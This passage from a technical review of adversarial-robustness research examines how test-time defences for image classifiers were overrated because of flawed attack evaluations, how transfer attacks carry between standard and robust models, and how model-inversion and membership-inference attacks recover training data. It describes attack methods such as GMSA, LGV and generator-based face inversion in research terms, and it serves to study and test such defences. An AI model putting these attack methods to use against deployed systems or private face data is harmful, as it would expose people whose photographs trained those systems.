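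Score-based purification, which is related to DiffPure, adds noise to the picture and removes it in ten steps, repeats this ten times and averages the classifier's outputs. Its designers did use BPDA and EOT, computing gradients as if the purifier returned its input. In their 2026 study of purifiers, Wang and colleagues explain that this shortcut can fail because diffusion purifiers substantially change even clean pictures, whereas blurring and JPEG compression return something close to the original. The approximate gradient therefore does not match what a diffusion purifier does.

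The shortcut was also unnecessary here, since every step of score-based purification has a usable gradient. Croce and colleagues computed the true gradient and averaged it over 200 runs, which cut robust accuracy from the claimed 69.7% to 33.7%. That is still far above a standard network's 0%, although the attack took only ten steps and a longer one might lower the accuracy further. Clean accuracy with the purifier was 86.9%. The robust WideResNet-28-10 described earlier has the same architecture and does better on both measures without a purifier.

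### Clean pictures in the attack set

SODEF's claimed gain depended partly on a software default. The defence passes a robust classifier's features through a layer that solves a differential equation, so that features an attack has slightly disturbed should settle back to a stable point. Its designers ran AutoAttack on SODEF directly. They also tried a transfer attack, running AutoAttack on the underlying TRADES model and giving the resulting images to SODEF.

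By default, AutoAttack returns the original picture if the attack fails or if the model had already misclassified it. The TRADES model withstood the attack on 53.9% of Croce and colleagues' 1,000 pictures, so at least 539 of the pictures AutoAttack returned were unperturbed. The model's clean accuracy is about 85%, so roughly another 150 were misclassified before the attack and also returned unchanged. That leaves only about 310 pictures with any perturbation.

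The perturbed share of the set is C(m) − R(m), the base model's headroom. That is 948 of 1,000 pictures for the standard WideResNet-28-10 but only 200 for the leading model on RobustBench, so four fifths of that model's test pictures would be clean.

Clean pictures inflate the score because they hide damage. A defence may mislabel a perturbed picture that the base model would have classified correctly, but the test can't reveal this if the defence receives the clean version instead. Let a be the defended model's accuracy on the clean versions of the pictures that the base model withstands, and let a′ be its accuracy on the same pictures with the failed perturbations left in. The inflation from this source is

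R(m) · (a − a′)

If a is 98% and a′ is 90%, the inflation is 4.3 points on the TRADES model and 5.9 points on the leading RobustBench model. It is zero on a standard network, because AutoAttack succeeds on every picture the network had classified correctly. The default setting therefore matters most in tests on robust models.

Croce and colleagues repeated the transfer attack with APGD, keeping the perturbation in every picture whether or not it had fooled TRADES. SODEF's robust accuracy was 60.9% on the default AutoAttack pictures and 52.2% on the APGD pictures. SODEF got 522 pictures right in the second test, so it must have misclassified at least 17 of the 539 that TRADES withstands on its own.

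The clean pictures account for only part of the 8.7-point difference. AutoAttack isn't designed to make the classifier confident in the wrong label, so a picture that fools the classifier may lie just across the boundary between two classes. A small disturbance from the defence can then push it back across. APGD kept increasing the loss, which made its perturbations harder to undo.

The same default inflated two other results. Contrastive purification scored 67.0% on AutoAttack's images and 63.9% on perturbations from APGD, and Hedge Defense scored 69.2% and 65.9%. These differences are smaller than SODEF's even though the base models are more robust. The formula predicts that the difference grows with the base model's robustness only when a − a′ stays the same, and a − a′ varies between defences.

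SODEF did not make the already robust Rebuffi model more robust. The SODEF paper reported 71.28% robust accuracy for the combination, compared with 66.56% for the Rebuffi model alone, but attacks by Croce and colleagues reduced the combination's accuracy to 64.20%.

### What testing on robust models did not prevent

These five defences were tested on robust models, as Ghamizi and colleagues recommend, but the reported gains still weren't real. The claimed scores exceeded the re-evaluated ones by 5 to 13 points on the robust models, compared with 29 to 52 points on weak base models. But most of the claimed gains on robust models were also small, so an error of five points was enough to make a loss look like an improvement.

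Some of the original papers contained warning signs. For self-supervised purification, a single-step attack often did more damage than PGD, a multi-step attack. In the AID-purifier paper, the adaptive attack was no more effective than one that ignored the defence. An attacker with more information should do at least as well, so a result like this usually means the attack is faulty.

A robust base model can't correct for an attack that misses many adversarial examples, and even established attacks can give very different results on the same defence. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) gives one defence's robust accuracy as 32.32% under the PGD attack its designers used, 8.16% under APGD and 0.71% under FAB, the attack in AutoAttack that searches for the smallest successful perturbation.

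Croce and colleagues' main table can't establish that test-time defences help weak models and harm robust ones, because it doesn't isolate the effect of the base model. All four changes on base models below 10% are positive, and all five on robust models are zero or negative. But no defence appears with both kinds of base model, the rows also differ in architecture and attack, and a model at 0% can't get worse.

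Croce and colleagues' tests of AID-purifier on three datasets come closest to a comparison. The defence lowered robust accuracy from 49.3% to 43.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 23.3% to 18.2% on CIFAR-100. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, it raised it from 10.5% to 29.1%, or to 25.0% under a longer attack.

The SVHN base model was adversarially trained but unusually weak. Croce and colleagues note that ordinary adversarial training can reach more than 40% on that dataset, so the purifier made up for only part of what better training would have provided. The dataset and budget changed along with the base model, so any of the three could explain the change of sign.

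### Defences that update the model during testing

A defence called runtime masking and cleansing (RMC) allows a cleaner comparison. For each test picture, RMC finds similar pictures in a set that includes adversarial examples, fine-tunes the network on them and then classifies the test picture. Defences that learn from the test inputs are called transductive. They are hard to attack because the attacker has to submit a picture before the model that will classify it exists.

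*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2021) proposes an attack for this situation, the greedy model space attack (GMSA). The attacker computes perturbations against the base model, then runs the defence on the perturbed inputs to get an updated model. Next, the attacker looks for perturbations that fool both models, runs the defence again and adds the newest model to the collection of models to fool. After several rounds, the attacker keeps the most damaging set of perturbations. A perturbation that fools the whole collection has a good chance of fooling the model the real defence produces.

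Chen and colleagues tested RMC on a standard network and an adversarially trained one. The perturbation budget was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on MNIST, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset and base model | Base model alone | RMC, AutoAttack computed on the base model | RMC, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 0.0 | 94.2 | 8.0 |
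| CIFAR-10, robust | 44.3 | 77.9 | 39.6 |
| MNIST, standard | 0.0 | 97.7 | 0.5 |
| MNIST, robust | 87.7 | 95.7 | 58.8 |

Under the strongest attack, RMC gained 8.0 points on the standard CIFAR-10 network and lost 4.7 on the robust one. On MNIST, it gained 0.5 points on the standard network and lost 28.9 on the robust one. Croce and colleagues' table couldn't show such opposite results for the same defence on the same data. The floor effect still applies to the standard networks.

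The choice of attack mattered even more than the choice of base model. Testing only with the transferred AutoAttack images would have shown large gains on both CIFAR-10 networks. Running GMSA on the standard network alone would have shown that RMC left it with 8.0%, far below the robust model without RMC. That result would have been a good reason to drop the defence, but not to expect it to do harm.

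### Dent on seven robust models

*Fighting Gradients with Gradients* (Wang, Ju and colleagues, 2021) made the most ambitious claim for a defence added to robust models. It reported that dent (defensive entropy minimisation) raised the robust accuracy of leading CIFAR-10 models by more than 20 percentage points, including from 59.5% to 82.3% for the Carmon model.

Dent adjusts a small set of parameters in the network's normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network, to lower the entropy of its answers to the incoming pictures. Entropy measures how evenly a classifier spreads its probability over the classes, so it is low when the classifier is confident. Dent repeats this adjustment each time the attacker changes the picture, so the attacker always works with the gradient of a model that is about to change. Wang and colleagues call this the defender's last-move advantage.

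Chen and colleagues tested the version of dent with the highest claimed scores on seven robust models, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The results below are averages over the seven models.

| Model and attack | Robust accuracy | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone, AutoAttack | 51.1% | |
| Dent, AutoAttack run on dent itself | 74.4% | 23.3 points |
| Dent, AutoAttack computed on the base model | 57.0% | 5.9 points |
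| Dent, PGD computed on the base model | 52.5% | 1.4 points |
| Dent, lowest score from any attack | 52.4% | 1.3 points |

PGD, which did not account for dent's updates, did far more damage than the attack designed to follow them. This was because Chen and colleagues chose loss functions that made the base model very confident in its wrong answers, and dent's small adjustments couldn't reverse those answers.

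Wang and colleagues also attacked the base model and passed the resulting pictures to dent, which seemed to raise the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained network from 42.0% to 50.0%. But they computed the perturbations with AutoAttack, and if they kept its default settings, at least 42% of the pictures contained no perturbation.

The remaining 1.3 points are an average of gains of up to 2.4 points and one loss of 0.6. This average also relies on the assumption that the pictures arrive in a fixed order. Chen and colleagues report that an attacker who can choose which pictures go into each batch can break dent completely.

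Wang and colleagues tested dent on standard networks too, at the much smaller budget of 1.5/255. With an added blur that dent adjusts for each batch, robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 8.8% to 45.4%. Chen and colleagues re-tested only robust models, so we can't tell from their results how much of this gain is real. For both kinds of model, Wang and colleagues used an attack that dent is designed to disrupt.

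In one of Wang and colleagues' smaller experiments, recalculating only the averages and variances in the normalisation layers raised the standard network's robust accuracy from 8.8% to 11.7%, but lowered the adversarially trained network's from 43.8% to 41.8%. They suggest that adversarial training had already estimated these quantities well for attacked pictures, and that new estimates from small batches only added noise. The budgets differed and the attacks weren't strong enough to test dent properly, so these results only justify further testing.

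### Retraining for every batch

Chen and colleagues also report a positive result for what they call transductive adversarial training. When a batch of test pictures arrives, the defender trains a new robust model from scratch with fresh random numbers. The attacker knows the procedure but not the random numbers, so can't compute perturbations on the actual model. They attacked the defence by training ten models the same way and looking for perturbations that fooled them together. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 54.12%, against 45.29% for ordinary adversarial training.

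The comparison is unequal because the attacker who faced the ordinary robust model had its exact parameters, while the one who faced the retrained model had only similar models to practise on. A robust model whose owner kept its parameters secret might get some of the same benefit without any retraining. Until someone includes such a model in the comparison, we can't tell how much of the 8.8-point gain comes from retraining rather than secrecy. Chen and colleagues also designed both the defence and its strongest attack. The computation alone would rule out the defence for most users, since adversarial training for each batch takes far longer than classifying the pictures.

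Some of the same researchers later combined learning from test pictures with the option to refuse to classify a picture. In *Two Heads are Better than One*, Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) report 73.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, compared with 66.6% for the best earlier result. They also prove that the combination can in theory tolerate perturbations three times as large as learning from test pictures alone can, but the procedure in the proof is too slow to use and may fail to find any suitable model.

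The comparison with 66.6% favours the method, because it gets credit for refusing an attacked picture, while an ordinary classifier has to label the picture correctly. A fairer comparison is with the detector that Tramèr's construction gives at the same budget, which has about 79% robust accuracy. The method's 73.9% is below that, so it is a plausible result for a practical method and not an unexpected advance in robustness.

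### Averaging over flips and crops

The gain claimed for test-time transformation ensembling (TTE) is smaller but better supported. TTE classifies the original picture along with mirrored and slightly shifted copies, and averages the outputs. In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Test-time Transformation Ensembling*, Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues added it to seven robust CIFAR-10 models and ran AutoAttack at 8/255. Robust accuracy rose on all seven, by 1.26 to 2.74 points (2.04 on average), and clean accuracy hardly changed.

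Pérez and colleagues chose the transformations so that they would be easy to attack. Flipping and cropping only move pixels, so an attacker can compute the exact gradient through them, and the shifts are fixed rather than random. AutoAttack therefore ran on the complete system without approximations. This makes TTE much more like an ordinary network than any of the defences in Croce and colleagues' study.

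Further tests found no sign of gradient masking. Robust accuracy fell to 0.01% when the perturbation budget rose to 64/255, as it should if the attack is working. Gradient-based attacks reduced accuracy more than the Square Attack, which does not use gradients. More attack steps also reduced accuracy, but the difference between 50 and 100 steps was only 0.01 points, so running the same attack for longer would probably not have removed the gain.

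It is more certain that flips and crops help than how much they help. Pérez and colleagues report the best combination for each model, which slightly exaggerates the improvement if they chose it using the same test images. On the TRADES model, however, all 13 combinations helped, by between 0.23 and 2.38 points. Adding only the mirrored copy gained 1.70 points and doubled the computation, while the best result required eight copies.

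TTE also helped a standard ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, raising robust accuracy from 16.18% to 29.81%. Pérez and colleagues used a budget of 2/255 for this test because the usual budget would have reduced the network's accuracy to about zero. The 13.6-point gain greatly overstates the 2 points that a robust model would gain, but both are improvements. On CIFAR-100, the standard network gained less than the robust models did, 0.96 points against an average of 1.29, so the difference between base models depends on the dataset.

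Whether TTE helps a robust model depends on how that model was trained, which a test on one robust model would not have shown. When Pérez and colleagues trained a TRADES model without shifted pictures, adding shifted copies at test time lowered its robust accuracy from 48.64% to between 41.39% and 47.04%. Adding blurred copies also harmed the original TRADES model, which hadn't seen blurred pictures in training.

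### Newer defences

Research since 2022 has taken more account of adaptive attacks, but small gains on robust models remain hard to verify. Kulkarni and Weng (2024), in *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense*, followed Croce and colleagues' recommendations and used robust models from RobustBench. They had noticed that a successful attack makes the units important for the wrong class more active and those important for the correct class less active. Their defence first predicts a class, then switches off the units in one late layer that matter little for that class and classifies the picture again.

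If the first guess is wrong, switching off units can't help. Kulkarni and Weng point out that a simple version of the defence would be no more robust than the base model against an attack computed on that model. They therefore take the first guess from several noisy copies of the picture. Any gain against an attacker who knows the defence then depends on this noisy guess being more robust than the base model's answer.

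The paper reports average gains of 2.6 points on CIFAR-10, 4.9 on CIFAR-100 and 2.8 on ImageNet, which shrink to about 1.5 points under attacks designed for the defence. It describes the 1.5 as an average in one place and a maximum in another. Either way, the gain is small enough that a better attack could remove it, as happened with MeanSparse.

Stronger attacks have kept lowering purifiers' scores. *FlowPure* (2025) proposes a purifier that uses a continuous normalising flow, a network that gradually transforms attacked pictures into clean ones. When the attacker could compute gradients through the whole system, no purifier in the paper's comparison kept more than 43% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and none reached 17% on CIFAR-100.

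*Keep It Real* (2025), which examines purifiers based on image compression, holds that purification should work whether or not the classifier behind it is robust. Lee and Kim's results contradict this, since their purifier helped a standard network but harmed Gowal70. *Keep It Real* also criticises researchers who improved an earlier purifier but tested the new version only with the attack that had broken the old one.

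## How attacks carry over between standard and robust models

Several of the false gains described so far came from transfer attacks, which compute perturbations on one model (the surrogate) and apply them to another (the target). Researchers use them when they can't follow gradients through a defence, and real attackers use them when they can't see inside the target. If a transfer attack fails, the target may be hard to fool, or the surrogate may have been the wrong kind of model.

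In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, a 2026 study of purifiers and robust models, Wang and colleagues placed DiffPure in front of a standard ResNet-50 and allowed perturbations of up to 4/255. When they computed the perturbations through a simple averaging filter, the system got 7.4% of the images wrong, only slightly more than the 4.8% without an attack. When they computed them through a small, fast diffusion purifier, it got 63.6% wrong. An evaluator who had tried only the filter would have estimated DiffPure's robust accuracy at about 93% instead of 36%.

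The same kind of mismatch arises between standard and robust classifiers.

### Making and scoring a transfer attack

The attacker runs an attack such as PGD on the surrogate, then submits the altered pictures to the target. In a pure transfer attack, the attacker gets no gradients or answers from the target while computing the perturbation. For a single small step, the effect on the target's loss is roughly

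change in loss ≈ Σᵢ gᵢ · δᵢ, where δᵢ = ε · sign(hᵢ)

Here g is the gradient of the target's loss and h is the gradient of the surrogate's, each with one entry per pixel value. The perturbation does the most damage if g and h have the same sign wherever g is large. The damage also depends on the size of g. Wang and colleagues found that the gradients of robust classifiers cluster much closer to zero than those of standard ones, so the same perturbation should usually do less damage to a robust target.

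Papers measure attack success in different ways. In one comparison discussed below, robust targets averaged 64.3% accuracy on clean pictures and 48.1% under a transferred attack. A paper could report the success rate as 52%, the share of attacked pictures the targets got wrong, or as 25%, the share of their original accuracy they lost. Wang and colleagues avoid this ambiguity in their classifier tests by using only pictures that every model gets right before the attack.

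### Standard surrogates against robust targets

In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) attacked a standard and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 5,000 ImageNet pictures. The three attacks below used a standard WideResNet-50-2 as the surrogate. MI-FGSM is a version of PGD with momentum, so each step keeps some of the direction of earlier steps. GHOST and LGV attack many slightly different copies of the surrogate, so the perturbation depends less on the quirks of one network. The entries are success rates in per cent.

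| Attack | Standard target, 4/255 | Robust target, 4/255 | Standard target, 16/255 | Robust target, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 57.8 | 1.5 | 88.8 | 10.5 |
| GHOST | 64.5 | 1.7 | 94.4 | 11.3 |
| LGV | 90.1 | 1.3 | 99.7 | 15.2 |

(Another table in the paper gives 2.9% for LGV against the robust target at 4/255.)

The robust ResNet-50 is much easier to fool than these figures suggest. AutoAttack, with full access to the model, succeeded on 43.8% of pictures at 4/255. Even the Square Attack, which needs no surrogate but can query the target up to 1,000 times per picture, succeeded on 16.1%. The transfer attacks failed on more than 90% of the pictures where AutoAttack succeeded.

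These attacks also didn't distinguish a weaker robust model from a stronger one. AutoAttack fooled a robust ResNet-18 on 50.5% of pictures and a robust WideResNet-50-2 on 42.9%, but MI-FGSM succeeded on only 1.28% and 1.34%. This test would probably not show whether a defence changed a robust model's resistance by several percentage points. A defence also appears to have almost no room to improve the result, because the undefended model already withstands about 98% of these attacks.

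### Swapping in a robust surrogate

Djilani and colleagues then compared a standard and a robust WideResNet-101-2 as surrogates. Their targets included ConvNeXt-L, a recent convolutional network, and Swin-L, a transformer, which processes a picture as a set of patches. The table gives success rates (%) for MI-FGSM at 4/255, with AutoAttack's for comparison.

| Target | Standard surrogate | Robust surrogate | AutoAttack with full access |
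|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 51.6 | 16.0 | Not reported |
| Robust ResNet-18 | 1.0 | 12.4 | 50.5 |
| Robust ConvNeXt-L | 0.6 | 9.7 | 26.0 |
| Robust Swin-L | 0.5 | 8.9 | 26.0 |
| MixedNUTS | 2.0 | 7.6 | 25.5 |

Across all 11 attacks in this experiment, using the robust surrogate raised success on robust targets by an average of 6.4 points and lowered it on the standard target by 35.2. MixedNUTS, which combines a standard and a robust network, fell between the two types of target. It was the easiest of the four protected targets to fool with a standard surrogate and the hardest with a robust one.

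Two of the 11 attacks, BASES and TREMBA, also query the target, so their results don't measure transfer alone. BASES achieved the highest success rate against Swin-L, 12.6%, using a robust Swin-B as one of its surrogates. The same researchers trained both models, and an attacker may not have a surrogate so similar to the target.

LGV provides the best evidence that the surrogate's robustness matters, and not just its architecture. The attack begins by training the surrogate further at a high learning rate. When Djilani and colleagues did this to the robust WideResNet-101-2, its robust accuracy fell to 0%. The resulting copies behaved like standard surrogates, and the attack succeeded 81.3% of the time on the standard ResNet-50 but only 1.6% on Swin-L. GHOST, which started from the same network but left its robust accuracy at about 52%, succeeded 18.0% of the time on the ResNet-50 and 8.2%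 on Swin-L.

Gradient measurements are consistent with this. On 1,000 images, the gradients of robust targets were more similar to those of robust surrogates than to those of standard surrogates, even when the architectures were very different.

### Robust surrogates at a larger budget

In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) conclude more broadly that adversarial training makes a network a better surrogate against both standard and robust targets. They adversarially trained 36 architectures but tested transfer on only some of them, using four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, each in a standard and a robust version. The attack, MIG, uses momentum and averages gradients over darkened copies of the picture. They ran it on 2,000 ImageNet pictures with a perturbation budget of 16/255.

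The table gives average accuracy in per cent. The last column is the share of clean accuracy that the targets lost.

| Surrogate | Target | Clean | Under attack | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 78.3 | 32.9 | 58 |
| Robust | Standard | 78.3 | 26.6 | 66 |
| Standard | Robust | 64.3 | 48.1 | 25 |
| Robust | Robust | 64.3 | 13.2 | 80 |

Awad and colleagues emphasise the 13.2% figure, which they call a security paradox, because attacks made on robust models seem especially effective against other robust models. Part of the effect comes from the robust targets' lower clean accuracy. Perturbations from robust surrogates reduced accuracy by 51.2 percentage points on the robust targets and 51.7 on the standard targets.

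The robust targets were also only mildly robust. Awad and colleagues trained them with a perturbation budget of 2/255 but tested transfer at 16/255, eight times as large. Attacking the eight targets directly with a faster version of MIG had already reduced their average accuracy to about 21% at 5/255, so it isn't surprising that the larger transferred perturbations did even more damage. The result is therefore little guide to how attacks transfer to models trained to resist larger perturbations.

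Wang and colleagues report even higher transfer from a robust surrogate to standard targets. With the same 16/255 budget, PGD perturbations computed on a robust Swin-B fooled four standard classifiers on an average of 78.5% of 500 pictures. One target was a standard Swin-B, on which the rate was 95.6%. With a standard ResNet-50 as the surrogate, PGD averaged only 6.2% on the three other architectures.

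That comparison changes the surrogate's architecture as well as its training, so the whole difference can't be attributed to robustness. A standard surrogate can also do better with a stronger attack. OPS, an attack designed for transfer, averaged 95.5% from a standard ConvNeXt-B. Wang and colleagues present the 78.5% as a warning about the budget, because perturbations of 16/255 may damage the image enough to confuse many models, even if they share no particular weakness.

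At 4/255, attacks transferred little in either direction between a standard and a robust ResNet-50. PGD perturbations made on the standard network fooled the robust one on 0.4% of pictures, and those made on the robust network fooled the standard one on 5.6%. Six attacks designed for transfer did little better, fooling the robust network on at most 2.2% of pictures and the standard one on at most 6.4%.

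### Budget, direction and architecture

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues separated the effects of budget and direction while keeping the architecture the same. They used LLaVA-1.5-7B, a vision-language model that answers questions about pictures, and changed only its image encoder. They compared standard CLIP with three robust versions of it, including FARE. The entries are ranges of PGD success rates in per cent.

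| Surrogate and target | 4/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard to robust | 0.0–0.6 | 0.4–0.8 |
| Robust to standard | 0.8–2.4 | 28.2–31.0 |
| Robust to another robust encoder | 6.0–11.8 | 23.8–34.8 |

Perturbations from the standard encoder hardly affected the robust ones at a budget of either 4/255 or 16/255. Perturbations from the robust encoders hardly affected the standard one at 4/255, but at 16/255 they did nearly as much damage as attacking it directly, which succeeded 39.6% of the time. This explains how Wang and colleagues could find poor transfer between the two ResNet-50s and still get 78.5% from the robust Swin-B.

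The approximation given earlier suggests why it matters which model is the surrogate and which is the target. Swapping them doesn't change the similarity between their gradients, but it does change the size of the target's gradient. A standard target has large gradients, so a big perturbation can fool it even if it only partly follows the target's gradient. Wang and colleagues offer a related explanation, that robust models respond mainly to the parts of a picture that show the object, which standard models also use, whereas perturbations from standard models rely partly on areas that robust models ignore.

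The results on standard targets are the hardest to reconcile. Robust surrogates did much worse than standard ones in Djilani and colleagues' experiment but slightly better in Awad and colleagues'. One likely reason is the larger budget in the second study, and another may be the milder adversarial training of its surrogates. Architecture also matters, because closely related standard networks tend to be fooled by the same perturbations, and Djilani and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 from a WideResNet, a close relative. The same effect appears in Awad and colleagues' data, where a standard DenseNet121 reduced a standard DenseNet201 to 8.45% accuracy and a robust DenseNet121 reduced it only to 11.95%. Against a standard ResNet152, the robust DenseNet121 did more damage, leaving 11.35% accuracy compared with 17.30% for the standard one. None of the three studies varied budget, training strength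 and architecture separately, so we can't tell how much each contributes.

All three agree that standard surrogates transfer poorly to robust targets. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) contains an apparent exception, a 43.4% success rate on an adversarially trained model for perturbations computed on four standard networks together. That rate probably consists mostly of pictures the model would have got wrong anyway, because a much weaker attack still scored 41.6% on the same model. On a standard transformer, the weaker attack's success rate was 18.2%, compared with 32.2% for the stronger one.

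How robust the surrogate is may matter less than whether it is defended at all. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by their accuracy under AutoAttack and picked a surrogate from each tenth of the ranking. For nine attacks, the correlation between the surrogate's robustness and how well attacks transferred to the other defended models ranged from −0.5 to 0.5. Ten surrogates are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. The study compared only defended surrogates, so it doesn't conflict with the finding that undefended ones do badly.

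### Which surrogates a test on a robust model needs

The first choice of surrogate is the robust base model without the defence, because it shares its parameters with the defended system and no other network is likely to be as close. In Wang and colleagues' tests at 4/255, PGD fooled a robust ResNet-50 on 32.2% of pictures when they attacked it directly, but on only about 7% when they used any of three other robust models as the surrogate. Evaluators also need to keep the perturbation in every picture, which AutoAttack doesn't do by default.

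Other robust models are useful as additional surrogates because they may fool the defended system on different pictures. They should cover several architectures and be trained with the same norm as the test. If the base model is secret, they are the best substitute. Standard surrogates are easy to add, but the failure of attacks built on them is almost no evidence that a robust model is safe.

The surrogate should also resemble the defence. For a diffusion purifier on a robust classifier, that means running the attack through another diffusion purifier in front of that classifier. Wang and colleagues tested purifiers only with a standard classifier, so we don't know whether their 63.6% success rate against DiffPure would be similar with a robust one. A system with both a standard and a robust network, such as MixedNUTS, should be tested with both standard and robust surrogates.

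Comparing a defence's gain on a standard network with its gain on a robust model also requires both standard and robust surrogates. If the surrogates are all standard, the robust model looks almost impossible to fool even without the defence. Using only robust surrogates makes the standard network look stronger than it is, at least at 4/255, where switching from standard to robust surrogates cut the success rate of MI-FGSM from 51.6% to 16.0%. The advice in Carlini and colleagues' 2019 guidelines to try attacks computed on a strong adversarially trained model therefore suits a robust target better than a standard one.

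If an attack changes the surrogate first, as LGV does, evaluators should remeasure the surrogate's robust accuracy before relying on the results. Even a well-matched surrogate can't replace a direct attack on the defended system. On Swin-L, MI-FGSM with the robust surrogate succeeded on 8.9% of images, about a third of AutoAttack's 26.0%.

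## Defences that protect training data

Some attackers try to recover a classifier's training data rather than make it give a wrong label. A face-recognition network, for example, may reveal what the people in its private training set look like. Most researchers test defences against these attacks on standard networks. The results may not hold for robust networks, because some of these defences may work by making the network less robust.

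### Two ways to recover training data

Model inversion reconstructs what a class looks like. In face recognition, each class is one person. Current attacks use a generator G, a network that turns a list of numbers z into a realistic face and that learned to do so from public photographs. The attacker picks a person c and searches for

min over z of L(G(z), c)

where L is the classifier's loss with c as the correct label. The search follows the classifier's gradients, so the attacker needs full access to the model. A separate classifier that knows the same people, called the evaluator, then tries to name each reconstructed face. Leakage is the share of faces that it identifies as the intended person.

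Membership inference asks whether a particular picture was in the training set. If half the pictures are members, guessing is right 50% of the time. A simple attack answers "member" whenever the classifier labels the picture correctly, which gives an accuracy of

½ · A(train) + ½ · (1 − A(test)) = ½ + ½ · [A(train) − A(test)]

where A is the classifier's accuracy on training pictures and on new ones. The bracket is the generalisation gap. A classifier with 100% accuracy on training pictures and 90% on new ones lets this attack succeed 55% of the time.

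### The claim that non-robust features protect privacy

Designers of several inversion defences assume that a network leaks because its internal signals depend too closely on the training pictures. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) reject this explanation in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, based on three experiments with FaceScrub, a set of photographs of 530 celebrities.

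The first defence tested, BiDO, penalises a statistical measure of this dependence. With its usual settings, BiDO didn't lower the measure at all. With other settings, the measure fell from about 72 to below 10 at three of four points in the network, but leakage was 81.5%, compared with 78.0% with the usual settings.

In the next experiment, a ResNet-152 trained on shuffled labels had to memorise its training pictures one by one. It reached 99.6% accuracy on them, but inversion failed. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a class of randomly assigned faces has no common appearance to reconstruct.

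Finally, they deleted 97.8% of the pixels from every training picture. The resulting network still leaked 59.2%, compared with 63.4% for an ordinary network whose training they stopped early to give it similar accuracy. The generator has already learned what faces look like, so it can fill in much of what was missing from the classifier's training pictures.

Torp and colleagues instead attribute privacy to non-robust features, patterns that help a classifier label new pictures correctly but that people can't see and tiny perturbations can reverse. A network that recognises someone by such patterns is of little use to an attacker trying to reconstruct that person's face.

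To test this, they ran AutoAttack on the defended networks, adding much smaller budgets because nearly all the networks had zero robust accuracy at the usual 8/255. The table gives results for a ResNet-152 on FaceScrub, in per cent. AT-AT is their own training method, described below.

| Defence | How it works | Clean accuracy | Leakage | Robust accuracy at 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 95.8 | 88.2 | 89.9 |
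| BiDO | Penalises dependence on the training pictures | 92.8 | 78.0 | 84.7 |
| MID | Limits the information that reaches the last layer | 95.0 | 39.1 | 77.0 |
| TL-DMI | Trains only the later layers on private pictures | 91.1 | 19.0 | 0.0 |
| AT-AT | Rewards non-robust features | 93.9 | 5.8 | 0.0 |

The networks that leaked less were also easier to fool. Across 18 networks, each with no defence or one of the first three defences in the table, a regression on clean accuracy and robust accuracy at three small budgets explained about 95% of the variation in leakage. Eighteen networks are few for a regression with five coefficients, and the estimated losses in robust accuracy are uncertain. Reducing leakage by one point was associated with a loss of 5.4 points of robust accuracy at a budget of 0.0005, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 58.3.

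The relationship also did not hold for defences that obstruct the attack's gradients. NegLS, which makes the classifier overconfident, had only 16.0% leakage but kept 76.9% robust accuracy at 0.0005. Torp and colleagues had expected this, since they don't think such defences rely on non-robust features.

### Making a network less robust on purpose

A correlation can't show that non-robust features cause privacy, so Torp and colleagues also changed the features directly. Their method, anti-adversarial training (AT-AT), minimises

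min over θ of E [ L(x, y; θ) + λ · min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y′; θ) ]

The first term is the ordinary training loss. For the second, the procedure picks a wrong person y′ at random, finds a tiny perturbation δ that pushes the network towards y′, and trains the network to answer y′ when δ is present. The network learns to rely on the perturbation rather than the visible face, whereas adversarial training teaches it to ignore such perturbations.

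In a test of AT-AT, ten ResNet-152s were trained, five of them chosen at random to receive its extra term. Average leakage was 6.5% in those five and 84% in the others. Because the assignment was random, AT-AT very likely caused the drop, but the attack's search may fail on such networks even when the information is still there. Results from a stronger attack, IF-GMI, are consistent with this possibility. On a DenseNet-169 trained with AT-AT on CelebA, another set of celebrity photographs, IF-GMI recovered 38.9% of the targets, while the default attack, PPA, recovered 8.6%. The undefended DenseNet still leaked far more than the defended one under IF-GMI, at 82.0%.

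The experiment also compares standard networks only with less robust ones, so it can't show that making a network more robust than usual increases leakage. Torp and colleagues didn't attack any adversarially trained networks. They used adversarial training only to compare its running time (3.10 hours) with that of AT-AT (2.14 hours).

They suggest that robust models may be "inherently privacy compromising" and cite earlier work in support, but they are extrapolating from their own measurements.

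### Inverting robust models

Mejia, Gamble and colleagues (2019), in *Robust or Private?*, attacked robust models directly. They report that three kinds of inversion attack on CIFAR-10, previously thought intractable, became feasible after adversarial training. They argue that on a standard network, the attacker's search usually ends at a meaningless pattern that strongly activates the class. Robust models have perceptually aligned gradients, which lead the search towards recognisable features.

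*Boosting Model Inversion Attacks with Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports that adversarial training with perturbations of up to 0.02 made a classifier more private, but larger perturbations could increase leakage.

The most detailed evidence comes from the follow-up by Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*. They adversarially trained two ResNet-152s on each face dataset, one with a smaller budget and one with a larger budget. They attacked these and a standard network with PPA, then gave the same reconstructed faces to two evaluators, an ordinary Inception-v3 and an adversarially trained one. The entries are in per cent.

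| Dataset and target | Clean accuracy | Leakage, standard evaluator | Leakage, robust evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub, standard | 94.3 | 82.3 | 46.3 |
| FaceScrub, trained at 0.01 | 92.8 | 67.6 | 93.4 |
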